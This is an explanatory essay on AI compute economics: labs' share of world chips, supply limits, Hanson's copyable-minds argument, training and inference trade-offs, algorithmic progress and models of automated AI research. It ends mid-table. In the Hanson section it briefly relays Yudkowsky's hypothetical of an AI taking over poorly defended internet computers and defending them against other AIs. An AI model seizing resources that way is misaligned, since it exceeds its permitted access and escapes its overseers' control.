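AI labs can't expand their compute faster than the world's stock grows indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100 per cent. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

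The room for growth may run out sooner, because other developers want those chips too. Epoch AI's later estimates, from September 2026, also cover Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The median estimates for the five developers total about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 per cent of a world stock of 16 million. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the stock tripled, they would be using every AI chip in the world in a little over three years, some time in 2029. If 12 million chips were in operation instead of 16 million, this would happen about a year earlier.

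This calculation overstates how much hardware the developers could get, because it assumes that everybody else gives up their chips. Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users, and Google rents about half of its machine-learning capacity to cloud customers or runs their AI services on it. Five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Two of the five have their own frontier AI laboratories, so they have little reason to let a competitor use all their computing power.

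Once the leading developers' share of the world's compute stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year to keep the world's stock of compute quadrupling annually. Capital spending on AI of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, which is over 6 per cent of the world's current annual economic output. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

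AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to make investors hopeful. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They calculate, without forecasting it, that revenue tripling every year would match the world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

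If spending grew more slowly, developers would still have more compute every year. If spending stayed flat and price-performance kept growing at the same rate, each year's purchases would add about one and a half times as much computing power as the previous year's.

### When every buyer expands at once

The laboratory with 1,200 chips could buy 200 more without affecting the price, because its order is tiny compared with the market. But when all the large developers try to double their stocks, they bid up the price or have to wait, because factories can make only so many chips in a year.

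How far the price rises depends on the *elasticity of supply*, ε, the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant and all buyers together multiply their spending by *m*, then, since spending is price times quantity:

price rises by a factor of *m*^(1/(1+ε))

quantity rises by a factor of *m*^(ε/(1+ε))

So when all buyers double their spending:

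| Elasticity of supply | Price | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output is fixed) | 2.00× | 1.00× |
| 0.5 | 1.59× | 1.26× |
| 2 | 1.26× | 1.59× |
| Unlimited | 1.00× | 2.00× |

The elasticity of hardware supply is close to zero over a few weeks, because almost no new data centres can open in that time. It is higher over several years, because companies have time to build factories and power stations.

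The rental market in 2026 illustrates inelastic supply. Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand despite record investment, partly because some of the money goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity.

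Chip production depends on several other industries that can't all expand at the same speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, limited production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. This helps explain why memory's share of component costs has risen. A chip designer with a better processor still has to compete with other designers for memory.

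Electricity limits where the chips can go. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's or 90 per cent of Britain's. OpenAI has forecast that its own capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. China and the United States can meet such demand more easily, and American developers favour states like Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and less red tape. They value a site that already has a large power connection and the necessary permits far more than an empty field. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers so that construction can proceed at all of them at once.

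Sources disagree about whether money has also become a limit. Epoch AI argues, based on Anthropic's loans, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives of the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the primary bottleneck. Both could be right about different borrowers. Most of Anthropic's lenders had Broadcom or Google backing the deal, and a smaller cloud company without such a backer would have to pay more or borrow less. Even the hyperscalers may soon depend more on outside money, since their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

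The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold, Epoch AI estimates. It also estimates that demand is between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion a second for requests of medium length. If both trends continued from those levels, demand would overtake supply in less than five months at the top of the range, or in about three years at the bottom.

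Use can't exceed capacity, but it can grow faster than capacity for a while if chips were idle before, or if providers move users to smaller models that need less computation per token. After that, higher prices or usage limits have to keep use within capacity. A developer in a crowded market therefore gets less from a larger budget than the price-performance trend implies. Four times the money would buy about six times the computing power if rents fell in line with the trend, but rents rose for much of 2026.

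### Hanson's argument about copyable minds

These price rises matter especially because copying software is free. The economist Robin Hanson worked this out for *emulations*, hypothetical computer simulations of individual human brains. He discussed emulations in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

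A skilled person can earn a high wage partly because it takes years to train another, but an emulation with the same skill could be copied in moments. Somebody has a reason to start another instance as long as it earns more than its hardware costs. Each new instance competes for work and lowers what the others can charge, until the last one earns only enough to pay for its hardware.

Let *v*(*n*) be what the *n*th instance earns in a year and *h* the yearly cost of its hardware. Owners keep adding instances while *v*(*n*) is greater than *h*, and stop when

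*v*(*n*) = *h*

Earnings and hardware costs can become equal in two ways. If factories can supply any number of chips at the same price, *h* stays constant and *n* grows until *v* falls to *h*. Most of the benefit then goes to customers, who get skilled work for little more than the cost of running a computer. If the number of chips is fixed, *n* can't grow, so owners of the software bid against each other for chips until *h* rises to *v*, and most of the benefit goes to whoever owns the chips. Hanson's conclusion that instances earn only their hardware cost holds in both cases.

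OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had the equivalent of about a million H100s on average, so it paid around $16,000 a year for each. At the rates from METR's software tasks, one H100 equivalent can do the work of 5 to 50 people on tasks that current models can handle. The hardware to do one person's work would then cost between $320 and $3,200 a year. If each person's work were worth $50,000 a year, a chip that did the work of only five people would, by this rough estimate, be worth $250,000 a year to its user, more than 15 times what OpenAI paid.

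If the last model instance added earns only its hardware cost, then chip prices in 2025 imply that it was worth a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, far less than a human employee. That seems plausible for models that could do parts of many jobs but seldom a whole one. A model that could replace an employee outright would create an enormous incentive to bid for chips, but buyers would find few extra chips on only a few months' notice.

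The argument assumes that many competitors own software of about the same quality. A developer with the only good model could earn more by limiting the number of instances and charging well above their hardware cost. That advantage may not last. In the debate, Hanson said that leaked information and shared standards help keep competitors close together. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on Epoch AI's capability index, though four months of exclusive use could still be very profitable.

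Anthropic's accounts loosely fit the idea that much of the value goes to hardware. Its revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and its compute spending in that quarter ran at nearly $40 billion a year, about 60 per cent as much. But a good part of the compute goes into research and training, so we can't tell from the accounts how much an instance that serves customers earns above its hardware cost. Several companies also share the value that goes to hardware. Nvidia can charge a high margin while its chips are scarce, and memory makers can do the same to Nvidia.

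Hanson's reasoning also requires *v* to fall as instances multiply. It would fall slowly if instances found new work to do, such as research projects that nobody had the staff for. The reasoning also depends on chips going to the highest bidder. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. A government that reserved chips for its own use would break this condition too.

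When chips become scarce, a long lease lets the renter benefit instead of the owner, at least for a while. If chips became ten times as valuable in 2028, the company that owns Anthropic's TPUs could not raise the rent until the five-year lease ran out, while a competitor that had waited to order would have to pay the new price.

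## What spending on larger training runs buys

If competition pushed the earnings of an instance down to the cost of its hardware, as in Hanson's argument, a developer would never recover the cost of training the model. Developers still spend more on training every year. They expect to charge more than the hardware costs, at least for a while, because a larger training run can produce a model that does things no number of instances of the old model could do.

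### A cost that every instance shares

Training happens once, so its cost per hour of work depends on how much work the model goes on to do:

**average cost per instance-hour = training cost ÷ hours served + chip rental**

An instance-hour is one instance running for one hour, and chip rental is the hourly cost of the chips it occupies. Suppose that a developer spends $5 billion on training and that the chips for one instance rent for $1 an hour:

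| Hours served | Training, per hour | Chip rental, per hour | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $2.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| 20 billion | $0.25 | $1.00 | $1.25 |

Two billion hours is about 230,000 instances running day and night for a year, and 20 billion is about 2.3 million. The hourly rental stays the same however many hours the developer serves. At a price of $1.50 an hour, the developer would lose $4 billion by serving 2 billion hours and make $5 billion by serving 20 billion.

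How much a developer should spend on training also depends on how many hours it expects to serve. Suppose another $5 billion would produce a better model, and customers would pay 50 cents an hour more for it. The larger run would lose money if the developer served 2 billion hours, because the improvement would bring in only $1 billion, but at 20 billion hours it would bring in $10 billion.

A developer can also spend more on training to make each instance cheaper to run. For any amount of training compute, some combination of model size and quantity of text gives the best result. The usual guide is the *Chinchilla* rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It increases model size and quantity of text in equal proportion as training compute grows. A developer that trains a smaller model on more text than this rule gives needs more training compute to reach the same quality, but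 the smaller model uses fewer operations to write each token.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that this method could cut the compute for running a model by a factor of up to 5, in exchange for about 16 times as much training compute. At the average rate over that range, doubling the training compute cuts the running cost by a third. In the example, doubling would raise the developer's training cost to $10 billion and lower the chip cost to 67 cents an hour. The average cost per hour would rise from $3.50 to $5.67 at 2 billion hours, but fall from $1.25 to $1.17 at 20 billion. The extra training pays for itself after 15 billion hours.

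Developers have moved a long way towards training smaller models on more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for the smaller ones. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models have shrunk relative to their Chinchilla size by about 42 per cent a year. There is a limit to how far they can shrink, and he cites one estimate that it is about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla size. He also cites a study which found that a model below a critical size never learns rare and complex tasks, however much text it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity.

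### Training more or thinking longer

A developer with spare compute can run more instances of its current model or train a better one. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for training and another 10²⁶ for running the model. It can double its output by running twice as many instances, which brings the total to 3 × 10²⁶. For the same total, it can instead double the training compute and get the same doubled output from a more efficient model. If doubling the training compute does have this effect, doubling both gives four times the output for twice the original compute, since all the instances benefit from the better training.

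Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of exchanging one kind of compute for the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest exchange they thought each one allowed, which comes to roughly these factors:

| Technique | Training compute | Compute at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | 16 | 5 |
| Removing weights that contribute little | 10 | 10 |
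| Searching through future moves in games | 40 | 40 |
| Many attempts, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Many attempts, when answers are expensive to check | 10 | 28 |

Their rule of thumb was that a technique can cut one kind of compute by a factor of about 10 while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. The million attempts in the fourth row help only when something like an automatic test can pick out the right answer.

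That work came before *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on several mathematics and science tests, a model without this ability would need about ten times the training compute to do as well as a reasoning model.

He also updates the estimate of how much extra run-time compute can make up for less training. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much at run time. But his two token counts differ only 14-fold, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token, so the true factor may be lower than 25. The models also date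 from different times, so better training methods may explain part of the gap.

In each period Ruiloba Portilla examined, longer reasoning stopped raising scores after a certain number of tokens, though newer models could usually benefit from more tokens. He also compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model, which took nine times as much compute to train, did better at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on the easier tau2-bench. For the hardest tasks, which a developer would most want a new model to do, extra compute at run time seems to be the poorest substitute for training compute.

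Where the exchange does work, there is a simple rule for dividing compute between the two uses. If *β* factors of ten in training can replace *α* factors of ten at run time, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to spend this share on training:

**training share = *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*)**

When the exchange is one for one, the product of training spending and running spending stays constant, so their total is lowest when the two are equal. The developer with 20 billion hours to serve spends $5 billion on training and $20 billion on chips to run the model. It could save $5 billion by spending $10 billion on each. With only 2 billion hours to serve, it should spend about $3.2 billion on each, so ten times the expected use justifies about three times the training budget. With Ruiloba Portilla's figures, the best share for training is only slightly higher, between 54 and 58 per cent.

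### How fast training runs have grown

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. The difference comes from chips that do more calculation per dollar. Some of the extra cost comes from longer runs, because a run that lasts twice as long occupies its chips for twice as long. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year. Growth in training compute therefore divides roughly like this:

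| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Longer training runs | 1.4× |
| More spending per day of training | 2.5× |
| More compute per dollar | 1.4× |
| Training compute | 5× |

At these rates, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth. Epoch AI's own figure is about a third for the period since 2018. Either way, longer runs will probably stop adding to growth before the other sources do.

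A long run has to start early, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *d* finishing on a given date achieves an amount of training proportional to *d* × *e*^(−*gd*). This is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year unless developers added chips faster. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length.

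Training compute has not grown steadily from model to model. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to expand the later stages of training on a smaller model. Those stages include reinforcement learning, which developers could at first expand very quickly because it used little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware.

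Training compute has also grown faster than the world's supply of new computing power. A developer can sustain this growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips and by giving a larger share of its own chips to the main training run.

### Where the training money goes

Most of what people call training spending pays for something other than the final run, the one that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the final runs' share of research and development compute at three companies:

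| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, disclosed their total spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it into dollars, using plausible ranges for chip rents and utilisation. Epoch AI summarises the released models' share of spending at the two companies as less than 30 per cent. The only estimate for the leading developers is OpenAI's, and it is two years old.

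The Chinese figures are also rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training spending, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. A dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than one spent on a final run, because chips stand idle between experiments or while engineers fix failed ones. Final runs may therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

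The $5 billion in the worked example happens to equal OpenAI's total research compute bill for 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs. If that $500 million were all there was to recover, the average cost would be $1.25 an hour at 2 billion hours and about $1.03 at 20 billion. A competitor who already knew which ideas worked could in principle get close to those figures.

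In practice, copying the leaders saves less than this. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower who learned a competitor's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

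Developers also have to divide their compute between research and customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025, after giving more to research the year before, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models. These splits are close to the equal division under the rule above, but only if all research compute counts as training. If OpenAI's final training runs still took a tenth of its research compute in 2025, the company spent about ten times as much on running models as on those runs.

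### Software gains that depend on scale

A larger run also increases the benefit of some software improvements. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They credited about a fifth of this progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the *transformer*, the design behind current language models.

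Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models, the largest with 29 million weights, and removed or replaced one improvement at a time. They measured each improvement's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Most gains were below 2. The product of all the gains was 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test brought the total to about 76.

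They then trained models of several sizes. The baseline was an LSTM, the kind of network that most developers used before the transformer. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but most of the later improvements gave about the same gain at every size.

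Extending these trends to a typical training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| To the Chinchilla balance of model size and text | 3.7× |
| All other improvements | 2.6× |
| Together | About 3,360× |

The value of the first two changes depends on the size of the training run, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer that kept training at 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give from better chips.

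The measured rate of software progress therefore depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose developers add one fixed improvement, worth a factor of 2, to their transformers and then only increase the size of their runs. Their algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing, but they don't improve after the first step relative to an ordinary transformer.

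This is good evidence that the gains differ at small and large scale, but weaker evidence for the exact figures. Gundlach and his colleagues extrapolate from models thousands of times smaller than current ones, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the 352 figure a lot. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain when Gundlach's team varies the difference between the trends by 25 per cent. Their reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training data, which they did not test, could explain part of the difference. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

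The result means that some apparent software progress comes from larger training runs. It doesn't show that researchers need runs of that size to discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of the innovations it catalogued would have been possible even under strict limits on compute, though this count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment.

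### If compute grows more slowly

If capability depends this much on compute, a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the length of that delay. It uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

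Their model has two equations. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and algorithms improve at a pace that depends on *E*, the compute for experiments:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

A larger *λ* means that more experimental compute speeds up research by more. A larger *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. That rate is steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

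growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

Faster growth in compute thus helps twice, once through larger training runs and once through better algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1 per cent. The growth rates are continuous ones. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

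This works only if *γ* stays constant. Whitfill and his colleagues checked this assumption using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. A single value of *γ*, about 0.45, fitted all 30 data points well, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after that. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens while compute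 is growing more slowly.

Allowing for the levelling-off makes the delays longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved while the number of researchers kept growing as before, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The authors state that their model rules out a software feedback loop, because they assume that research depends on experimental compute and not on the amount of research labour. The model therefore can't show whether AI researchers would make up for slower growth in compute. The slowdown is also hypothetical. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

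### Do better algorithms reduce spending?

In early 2025 many commentators thought that better algorithms would reduce demand for chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released strong models, and Pethokoukis reports in *DeepSeek drama* that the company claimed to have trained one of them, V3, for only $5.6 million. If a laboratory can get the same model for a fraction of the price, it seems to have less reason to buy chips.

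The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. But comparing DeepSeek's figure with another company's whole research budget exaggerates the saving. If DeepSeek's final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of its research compute, as at the three companies above, the total cost of developing V3 would be about $25 million to $60 million.

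Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* takes the opposite view and predicts that spending on AI compute will rise even as a share of the economy. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a unit of effective compute costs half as much. A laboratory that spends $5 billion on training can then get the same result for $2.5 billion. If it uses one and a half times as much effective compute as before, it spends $3.75 billion. If it uses three times as much, it spends $7.5 billion. Spending therefore rises only if demand for effective compute more than doubles when its price halves.

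The evidence since 2020 supports Epoch AI's view, at least for the leading developers. Each year, algorithms became about three times as efficient, but the cost of a frontier training run still rose 3.5-fold. That doesn't prove that better algorithms caused the higher spending, since investors might have paid for larger runs anyway. But Gundlach's results suggest that they could have, because a method that saves far more compute in a large run than in a small one gives a developer a reason to make its runs larger.

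Growing use also favors larger training budgets, because a developer that expects to serve more hours can justify a more expensive model. You and Bye report that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. Better algorithms for running models have a less certain effect. If they halve the cost of chip rental in the worked example, the best training budget for 20 billion hours falls from $10 billion to about $7 billion. It rises above $10 billion only if the lower price more than doubles the hours that customers want.

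A company that is content with last year's capability can spend less on training each year. A leading developer would also have reason to spend less if customers stopped paying more for better models, or if larger runs stopped producing them.

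## Why a software improvement reaches every chip at once

When a developer finds a more efficient way to run its models, it can load the new software onto every chip it already has. A better chip design helps only as the developer buys new chips.

Suppose that a laboratory has 100 units of chips and buys 50 more each year, so that it has 150 after one year. If chip designers double the computing power that a dollar buys, the same budget brings in 100 units a year, and the laboratory has 200. If its own researchers double the efficiency of its software instead, its 150 units do the work of 300:

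| | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Chips twice as good per dollar | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Software twice as efficient | 200 | 300 | 400 |

The software improvement always leaves the laboratory 100 units further ahead than better chips would, which is the size of its original stock. If *S* is the original stock, *P* the yearly purchases and *m* the factor of improvement, then after *t* years better chips give *S* + *mPt* and better software gives *m*(*S* + *Pt*). The difference is (*m* − 1)*S*, and it disappears only when the laboratory retires its original chips.

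The difference matters less to a fast-growing laboratory. If this one tripled its stock in a year, as the whole world did in 2025, it would buy 200 units instead of 50. It would then have the equivalent of 500 units with the better chips and 600 with the better software, a lead of 20 per cent. At that pace, the main benefit of better software is that the laboratory doesn't have to wait for it.

### Gains that take longer to spread

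Some software improvements need a new training run, because a change to the way a developer builds or trains its models can't help a model it has already trained. Suppose our laboratory has to use 40 of its 100 units for three months to train a model that needs half as much computing power to run. It has only 60 units for running models during those months, and the equivalent of 200 afterwards. The extra output then makes up for the lost capacity in about five weeks, so retraining is well worth it.

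Other improvements suit only one kind of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where efficiency gains come from, puts these in a separate category that includes storing weights with fewer digits, dividing the work among chips, and FlashAttention, which arranges the calculation so that chips read from memory less often. Engineers may have to redo such work for a new chip, and the essay points out that there is always a ceiling on the gains. Some of this work only stops utilisation from falling as chips get faster.

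The gain can also be larger in larger training runs, as with the transformer, so a laboratory with few chips may benefit less. And an improvement reaches only the chips of developers who know about it, at least until somebody publishes or leaks the method.

### A loop that needs no new chips

If AI systems do the research, an efficiency gain gives the developer more researchers on the same chips, and they can look for the next gain. The usual way to model this starts with an equation for research in general:

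*dA*/*dt* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is efficiency in running models, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant for each researcher's productivity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the equation to a 1995 paper by Jones on economic growth. It is also the equation Whitfill and his colleagues used, except that it has researchers in place of compute for experiments.

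The parallelisation exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The idea-difficulty exponent *β* is above 0 if researchers find the easy improvements first. With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency then grows more and more slowly.

AI researchers change this because their number depends on *A*. If *C* is the inference compute that the developer gives to research, and *A* stands for utilisation divided by compute per instance, then the number of running instances is

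*L* = *CA*

Putting this into the research equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives

**growth rate of *A* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*)**

Doubling the chips multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, while doubling efficiency multiplies it by 2^(*λ*−*β*), which is always less. Both give the developer twice as many researchers, but doubling efficiency uses up some of the easier ideas, so they face harder problems.

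| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling the chips | 1.52× | 1.32× |
| Effect of doubling efficiency | 1.15× | 0.87× |

Somebody has to pay for each doubling of the number of chips, and each one costs about twice as much as the last if chip prices don't fall. The loop itself produces the doublings of efficiency. Suppose the first efficiency doubling takes six months and the laboratory buys no more chips. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the next five take 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 and 3.0 months, so after about two years the same chips run 64 times as many instances. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, the next five take 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 and 12 months, and the same gain takes well over four years.

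*L* = *CA* leaves out human researchers, who matter a lot early on. If people still do nine-tenths of the research, doubling the efficiency of AI adds only 10 per cent to the total labour. If we assume for simplicity that human and AI labour are interchangeable and that the number of people is constant, progress on fixed chips speeds up only once AI does more than *β*/*λ* of the research, which is two-thirds when *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. Until then, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows. A laboratory could therefore automate half of its research and see no acceleration from the loop until later.

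The equation also assumes that all instances are equally able and need no chips besides the ones they run on. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of instances grows while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But it would not be a lower bound if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the research.

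### When the loop fades

On fixed chips, if *λ* is below *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. Efficiency keeps growing, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

Steady growth in chips prevents the slowdown. Suppose *C* grows at a constant rate *g*. This raises the growth rate of *A* through *C*^*λ*, while the growth of *A* itself lowers it through *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If efficiency grows slowly, the effect of the extra chips is stronger and progress speeds up. If efficiency grows quickly, the growing difficulty of new ideas is stronger and progress slows. The two effects balance when *λg* equals (*β* − *λ*) times the growth rate of *A*, so in the long run:

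**growth rate of *A* = *λg* ÷ (*β* − *λ*)**

With *λ* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.6, efficiency grows at twice the rate of the chips. If a laboratory's research chips grew 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for new computing power, its efficiency would grow about 6× a year (2.5 squared). If its spending stayed flat and its chips improved at the recent rate of 1.49× a year, its efficiency would still grow about 2.2× a year.

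A human workforce that grew at rate *g* would raise efficiency at a rate of only *λg*/*β*, or two-thirds of *g*. In this example, the loop therefore triples the effect of a growing research workforce, even though it would fade on its own. The multiplier gets very large as *λ* approaches *β*. With *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.55, efficiency grows ten times as fast as the number of chips. A laboratory with such a loop would see very fast progress as long as it kept buying chips, and its researchers could easily mistake this for self-sustaining acceleration.

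### Estimating the returns to research

The loop speeds up on fixed chips if the returns to software research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, are above 1. Here *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough extra labour to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AI instances that write research papers. One instance writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two instances. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two instances need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four instances need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third, so progress slows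 down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. The value of *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

In the real world, *r* can be estimated from past human research. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, all but the last of them from Epoch AI:

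| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
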